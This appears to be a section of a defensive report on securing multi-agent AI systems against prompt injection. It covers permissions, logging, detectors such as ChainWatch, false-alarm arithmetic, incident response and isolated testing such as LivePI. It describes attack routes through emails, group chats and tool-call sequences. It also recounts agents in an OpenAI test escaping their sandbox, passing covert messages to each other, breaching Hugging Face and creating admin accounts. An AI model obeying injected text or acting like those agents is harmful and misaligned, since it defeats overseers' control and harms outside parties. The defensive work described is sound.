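Repeated attacks are the main reason to start with permissions. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated attacks on agents with 12 tools. The best text-based defence, which marked untrusted text and used a detector, let through 7% of single attacks, but attackers who could adapt over up to 25 attempts always succeeded. A monitor that allowed only actions tied to the user's task let through 4% of single attacks, and adaptive attackers succeeded 8% of the time.

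The simulation assumed that text-based defences weaken with each attempt, so the 100% result partly reflects that assumption. The researchers also tested two small Qwen2.5 models against fixed attacks, with 156 attacked runs for each defence and model. Behind the monitor, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of runs and the larger in 84%, but the attack succeeded in only 1.3% and 7.7% of runs. The marking and detector reduced the rate at which the models obeyed the attacker to 12% for the smaller and 0% for the larger. The text-based defence therefore did better than the monitor on the larger model, which contradicted the simulation's assumption.

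A company can block more attacks by defining permissions more narrowly. Of 33 attack variants that worked without a defence, a simple list of allowed tools would let through 27, careful checks on the details of each action would let through six, and permissions tied to the task would let through one. In the purchasing system, allowing the payments agent to "make payments" would be like the simple list, because a fraudulent payment uses the same tool as a genuine one.

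There are good arguments for starting with inputs as well. Cleaning text produced the largest single reduction in Paul and Nandy's experiment, and an email filter covers every attack path that starts with email. Filters are quick to install and don't require the company to redesign its agents. Most importantly, permissions can't stop harm done through an action the task needs. If the main worry is that the research agent will recommend the wrong printer, removing its access to the bank won't help. In the simulation, the attacks that got past the task-bound monitor were false reports and permitted emails with harmful contents.

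The evidence doesn't show which links are best to cut in every system, because studies have measured how systems fail more often than which defences work best. Yang and colleagues found 44 works devoted to evaluating the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, but only 16 of the 42 also tested a defence.

Permissions are still the better starting point when the harm requires authority that the company can withhold. A company can confirm that an action is impossible by inspecting an agent's permissions, but it has no equivalent way to confirm that a filter will stop every future malicious email. Potential losses also tend to be larger where agents hold such authority.

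### A recommended order

1. Put a fixed check immediately before the harmful action, or remove the agents' permission to take it. This comes first if the company controls the tool, can state the rule exactly and can keep agents from changing the information the rule uses. In the purchasing system, the payment service should accept only approved accounts.

2. Remove permissions that give attackers another route or weaken the check. The mail agent shouldn't edit bank details even if the approved list is in place, because an employee might copy a false number from the supplier record onto the list. This step depends on a person or a fixed program being able to take over the work.

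3. Restrict what agents can store and send to one another, and keep open-ended tasks away from agents that hold dangerous permissions.

4. Ask a person to approve rare, serious actions that no fixed rule can judge. The permission checks should come first. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated human approval without them, a compromised model that kept sending requests obtained a severe action in at least 92.6% of runs, even with a reviewer who never tired. A limit on the number of requests would address this, though the reviewer's error rate in the simulation was an assumption.

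5. Filter inputs, and measure completed tasks as well as blocked attacks. One filter that leaves the agent useful is better than several that interfere with one another. A second should detect attacks in a different way, so that the same email is less likely to defeat both.

This order assumes that the worst outcome is an action, such as a payment or a deletion. If the worst outcome is false or biased content, filters and independent fact checks should come first.

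It also assumes that the company has time to change its permissions. If that will take weeks, the company can add a filter immediately, but it should switch off automatic payments to new or changed accounts in the meantime.

The agencies' advice applies most directly when a task needs broad authority and the company can't write a rule that separates harmful actions from useful ones. The company should then not give the task to agents until it can narrow the authority or make the task's actions reversible.

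## Detecting a path in progress and testing the defences

Even well-chosen controls can leave some paths open, so the company also needs to detect when someone is using one. On the short route through the purchasing system, weeks can pass between the email that changes a supplier's bank details and the payment. Each action is part of an agent's normal job, so a check that examines them one at a time finds nothing wrong. The fraud becomes visible only when someone connects the payment to the email that supplied the account number.

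Narayan and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which sequences of individually harmless tool calls achieved the attacker's goal more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.1. Jiang and colleagues built 644 test cases in 28 environments for attacks that develop over many steps. They found that defences designed for a single exchange often failed against these attacks.

### What a log has to connect

| What to record | In the fraudulent payment |
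|---|---|
| The original request | A manager approved a standing arrangement with the supplier |
| The source of each input | The account number came from an outside email address |
| The sender | The mail agent changed the supplier record |
| The delegated authority | The mail agent had permission to edit bank details |
| The component versions | The model, instructions and skills the mail agent was using that day |
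| The action and its result | The payments agent paid the new account, and the bank accepted the payment |

A shared identifier should link these entries and stay with the account number in the supplier record. MCP doesn't require software to log tool calls, so a company that relies on the standard alone may have no record of them.

Like the origin record, the log should come from the software that carries the agents' messages and tool calls, not from the agents. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, adds that protecting a record against alteration doesn't prove that its contents are true or that the log is complete.

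Brömme classifies a gap in a log by whether the relevant system was recording at the time. Suppose the log contains no approval for a payment. The approval is "unobserved" if the approval system was recording normally, and "unknown" if the system was down. Neither status proves that nobody approved the payment, but "unobserved" is a stronger reason to investigate. Brömme's proposal is a conceptual draft and has no measured results.

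Investigators need to know which agent changed which object, but even a complete log of those changes isn't enough to detect an attack. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), logs provided this information in all 21 attacks, and equally well in 21 matching runs without an attack.

### How ChainWatch would follow a sequence

ChainWatch, which Narayan and colleagues described in July 2026, is a design for software that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and watches for suspicious sequences of tool calls. It would convert each call into 20 numbers that describe the kind of action, the sensitivity of its inputs, the movement of data, the timing, and warning signs in the tool's output.

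A hidden Markov model would then estimate which stage of an attack the session has reached. This is a statistical model for a process that nobody can observe directly. The hidden part here is the attack's stage, and the tool calls are the evidence. The model combines how likely each stage is to follow the previous one with how likely each stage is to produce the latest call:

P(stage now | all calls) ∝ P(latest call | stage now) × Σ P(stage now | previous stage) × P(previous stage | earlier calls)

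Earlier calls can change how much a later one raises the model's estimate of data theft. In an invented example, an agent sends data outside the company, and such a call is six times as likely during data theft as during any other stage. If the earlier calls looked entirely routine, and theft follows routine activity 5% of the time, the estimate would be 24%. If the earlier calls instead gave a 30% chance that the attacker was already gaining access to sensitive data, a stage that theft follows 40% of the time, the estimate after the same outgoing call would be 52%.

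ChainWatch would apply five rules to the estimated stages and other features of the last ten calls. The right-hand column below lists ordinary work that might also match each rule.

| Pattern | Planned response | Ordinary work that might match |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the available tools, then reading sensitive data | Warn a person | A new agent checks its tools before opening a contract |
| Sensitive data involving two or more servers | Warn a person | A task uses both the mailbox and the accounts system |
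| Reading data, then sending it out | Block the call | A manager asks an agent to email a contract to a supplier |
| Jumping ahead by two or more stages | Warn a person | A short task goes straight to an important action |
| Changing a configuration late in the sequence | Block the call | An administrator asks an agent to add a connector |

Narayan and colleagues call ChainWatch a "design specification". They traced it through five attack scenarios using illustrative values, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. In one scenario, they report a critical alert even though the only rule that applies is supposed to produce a warning.

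The design also lacks a hidden state for ordinary work. All six states represent stages of an attack, so the model would have to assign attack stages to harmless sessions too. The ten-call window is longer than the documented attacks the design draws on, which took four to seven calls, but it is far too short to catch fraud in which bank details change weeks before the payment. To catch that, a detector would have to track the account number's recorded origin across sessions.

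### Detectors with measured results

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) evaluates detectors that examine a whole session after it ends. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests several other detectors, including AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request.

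| Detector | Test data | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's decision-tree method, which reads inputs and outputs | RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| The same method, retrained | ATBench | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Abbasi and colleagues' sequence model | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% |
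| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% |

Evidence is mixed on whether following the order of calls helps. Zavrak's best method on RAS-Eval pooled the contents of a session, ignoring their order, and beat neural networks that used the connections between calls. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, however, a sequence model raised fewer false alarms than a simpler model that counted tools and measured general behaviour (4.5% against 19.2%), but also caught fewer attacks (68.2% against 77.1%).

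Access to the content of tool calls made a clearer difference. Given only tool names, response lengths and a short code computed from the inputs, Zavrak's neural network ranked an attacked session above a clean one 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the content, this rose to about 92%. Even then, in one test run, the network caught only 37% of attacks that changed just a tool's inputs, compared with 87% of those that changed both inputs and outputs. Changing an account number in an otherwise normal payment alters only the inputs, but the payment service's approved list would catch it.

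A detector can also fail on unfamiliar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name from their sequence model, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. None of the detectors they trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck, which they hadn't trained on either data set, ranked AgentDojo sessions correctly about 93% of the time. Meta had already evaluated it on AgentDojo, so that result may be somewhat optimistic.

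A detector that works well on one link in an attack path may miss attacks on others. In Paul and Nandy's six-agent experiment, the anomaly detector worked much better against attacks on the orchestrator than against hostile tool output. Attackers may also learn to avoid detection, but Abbasi and colleagues found that only one of the 11 published evaluations they reviewed tested attackers who adapted to the detector.

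### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a company runs one million sessions, ten of which contain attacks. If its detector catches 84% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless sessions, it would produce about eight true alerts and 10,000 false ones. These rates are illustrative.

If a is the share of sessions with an attack, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are true is:

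r × a / (r × a + f × (1 − a))

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Staff time at ten minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 8 | About 10,000 | 0.08% | 1,668 hours |
| 0.1% | About 8 | About 1,000 | 0.8% | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | About 8 | About 100 | 8% | 18 hours |

Reducing false alarms matters far more here than catching the last two attacks, because detecting every attack would add only one or two true alerts and leave all the false ones.

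Published tests can hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. Attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the mixed test sets in the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed. They calculated that if attacks made up 2% of sessions, still 2,000 times the rate in the example above, their simpler model would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and their sequence model about three.

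The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless work being monitored. The simpler model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks. A company should therefore measure false alarms on its own traffic before relying on a detector.

The company can also run the detector only when a serious action is about to happen. Suppose just 2,000 of the million sessions change bank details, and all ten attacks are among them. With the original 1% false-alarm rate, the company would get about eight true alerts and 20 false ones, few enough for a person to investigate. This approach would miss attacks with other goals, and it would prevent a harmful change only if the detector worked before the session ended.

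### What to do after an alert

If an alert suggests that an attack is under way, the company should respond in this order:

1. Stop consequential actions. In the purchasing system, the payment service should hold all payments and the database should refuse changes to bank details. Telling the agents to stop isn't enough, because a hijacked agent may ignore the instruction.
2. Revoke every credential the affected agents held or could read, including any key that could create new credentials.
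3. Isolate the agents and data stores that received content from the hijacked agent.
4. Preserve the logs, memories and component files before anyone resets or deletes them. Someone can begin this earlier if it doesn't delay the first three steps.
5. Remove poisoned memories, false records and malicious components, then restart from versions known to be clean.
6. Check downstream systems, including the bank, suppliers and anyone else whose data or credentials the agents used.

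The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre likewise advises stopping ongoing harm first, with reversible measures. For suspected tool abuse, these include disabling tools or making them read-only. A company that can pause payments with little disruption can reasonably act on an uncertain alert.

Stopping only the agent that caused the alert often fails because other agents have already read its output. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested several responses in 42 runs where an agent had produced faulty data. Its software records what each agent reads and uses those records to trace where the faulty output went.

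| Response | Runs with no further faulty actions | Unaffected work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent's tasks | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel all the agents' tasks | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Pause everything the faulty output reached | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Block selected actions and connections on its route | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling queued actions would have helped little in the workflow tests, because agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable harmful actions when the alert arrived. The other 75 would have come from work that hadn't yet started.

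These results depend on a correct alert, which the researchers supplied, and on every message and action passing through their software. They didn't test attackers who tried to avoid being recorded. The results also depend on speed. In a stress test with 63 agents, the central log fell as much as 91 seconds behind, and more faulty actions followed the alert in 21 of 22 runs.

Containing the spread doesn't correct false information that agents have already stored. In a smart-home test, an assistant read a false schedule before the alert and kept it in its conversation memory. None of the responses to the alert restored correct answers, so someone would still have had to clean the memory.

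An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows the harm that can follow an incomplete response, although no outside attacker was involved. Agents taking internal cybersecurity tests had shared credentials for a software store, where they also left one another messages. They exploited flaws in the store to escape their isolated environment and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, in search of answers.

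According to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders found that agents were using the store to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy traffic had made the store unavailable, OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed testing on 7 July, although its incident-response leaders had not recognised the importance of the messages. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

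Because removal was incomplete, agents running a different model were able to regain administrator access on 19 July, using key material that earlier agents had left in the store. Responders then disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among preserved files, which helped the two companies establish that they were investigating the same incident.

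Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July, so what is known about the decision not to stop the test in June comes from OpenAI's own account.

### Testing the whole path safely

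A company can find some of these gaps before an attacker does by testing an isolated copy of its system. The copy needs the same models, instructions, permissions and connections as the live system, but it must use fake data and test accounts and have no route to real suppliers or the bank. Testers then introduce a harmless marker, such as a dummy account number, and record how far it travels.

Suppose 200 test emails in the purchasing system contain a dummy account number. The results might look like this:

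| Point reached | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| The mail agent reads the dummy number | 200 |
| The number enters the supplier record | 40 |
| The payments agent tries to pay it | 36 |
| The payment service accepts the payment | 0 |

The attack success rate is 0%, but in 36 tests the payment service was the only control that prevented a false payment. Reporting only the success rate would hide how much the company depends on that service.

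The opposite problem arises if an email filter stops all 200 messages, because the test then never reaches the later controls. Testers should therefore also start partway along the path, for example by putting the dummy number directly into the supplier record. Defences can also block useful work, so testers should run the company's ordinary tasks and compare the completion rate with that of the undefended copy.

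Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) give a detailed example of realistic testing in *LivePI*, although they test one agent rather than several. They ran OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with working email, chat and web access, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance. They controlled all the accounts. Their 169 cases used seven channels and five harmful goals: stealing wallet information, forwarding private email, disabling security controls, running untrusted code and transferring cryptocurrency.

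An attack counted as successful only if the hostile content affected the agent and the harmful goal was achieved. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked for concrete effects, such as a sent email or a changed security setting. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across five models from early 2026.

| Channel | Cases per model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
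|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat, in three applications | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Posts on the text-sharing service Gist | 50 | 0% | 20% |
| All channels | 169 | 10.7% | 29.6% |

The group-chat attack required an agent in a group where an unverified person could post. OpenClaw gave that person's messages the same label as the user's requests, although it labelled tool output separately. An outsider's text could therefore reach the model as instructions and lead to any of the five harms. The platform should label group messages as untrusted and check the sender's authority before an agent acts on them.

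Overall rates can hide a weakness like this. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest total, but 15 of its 18 failures came from group chat. Without that channel, its rate would have been about 2%. The repository results are also alarming, but four cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for incoming text and a check before each tool call, and tested both with GPT-5.3-Codex. The attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted nine of 899 tool calls, or 1%. If each interruption affected a different task, about 7% of tasks would have needed human attention or lost a call. The researchers didn't report how many tasks the defended agent completed.

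Seven of the defence's rules were written for the resources in this environment, so the result doesn't show that the defence would protect another system. The attack cases also were not repeated, and the model that judged success came from the same family as one of the models under test.

Passing all 169 cases doesn't prove that the attacks' true success rate is zero. If the cases were independent and representative of future attacks, a true rate as high as 1.8% would be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. New kinds of attack, or attackers who adapt to the defence, could succeed more often.

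Test results also apply only to the version tested. In LivePI, changing only the model moved the attack success rate for local documents from 0% to 50%. A company should repeat the attack tests and the ordinary tasks whenever it changes a model, an agent's instructions, a component, a permission or a connection between agents.
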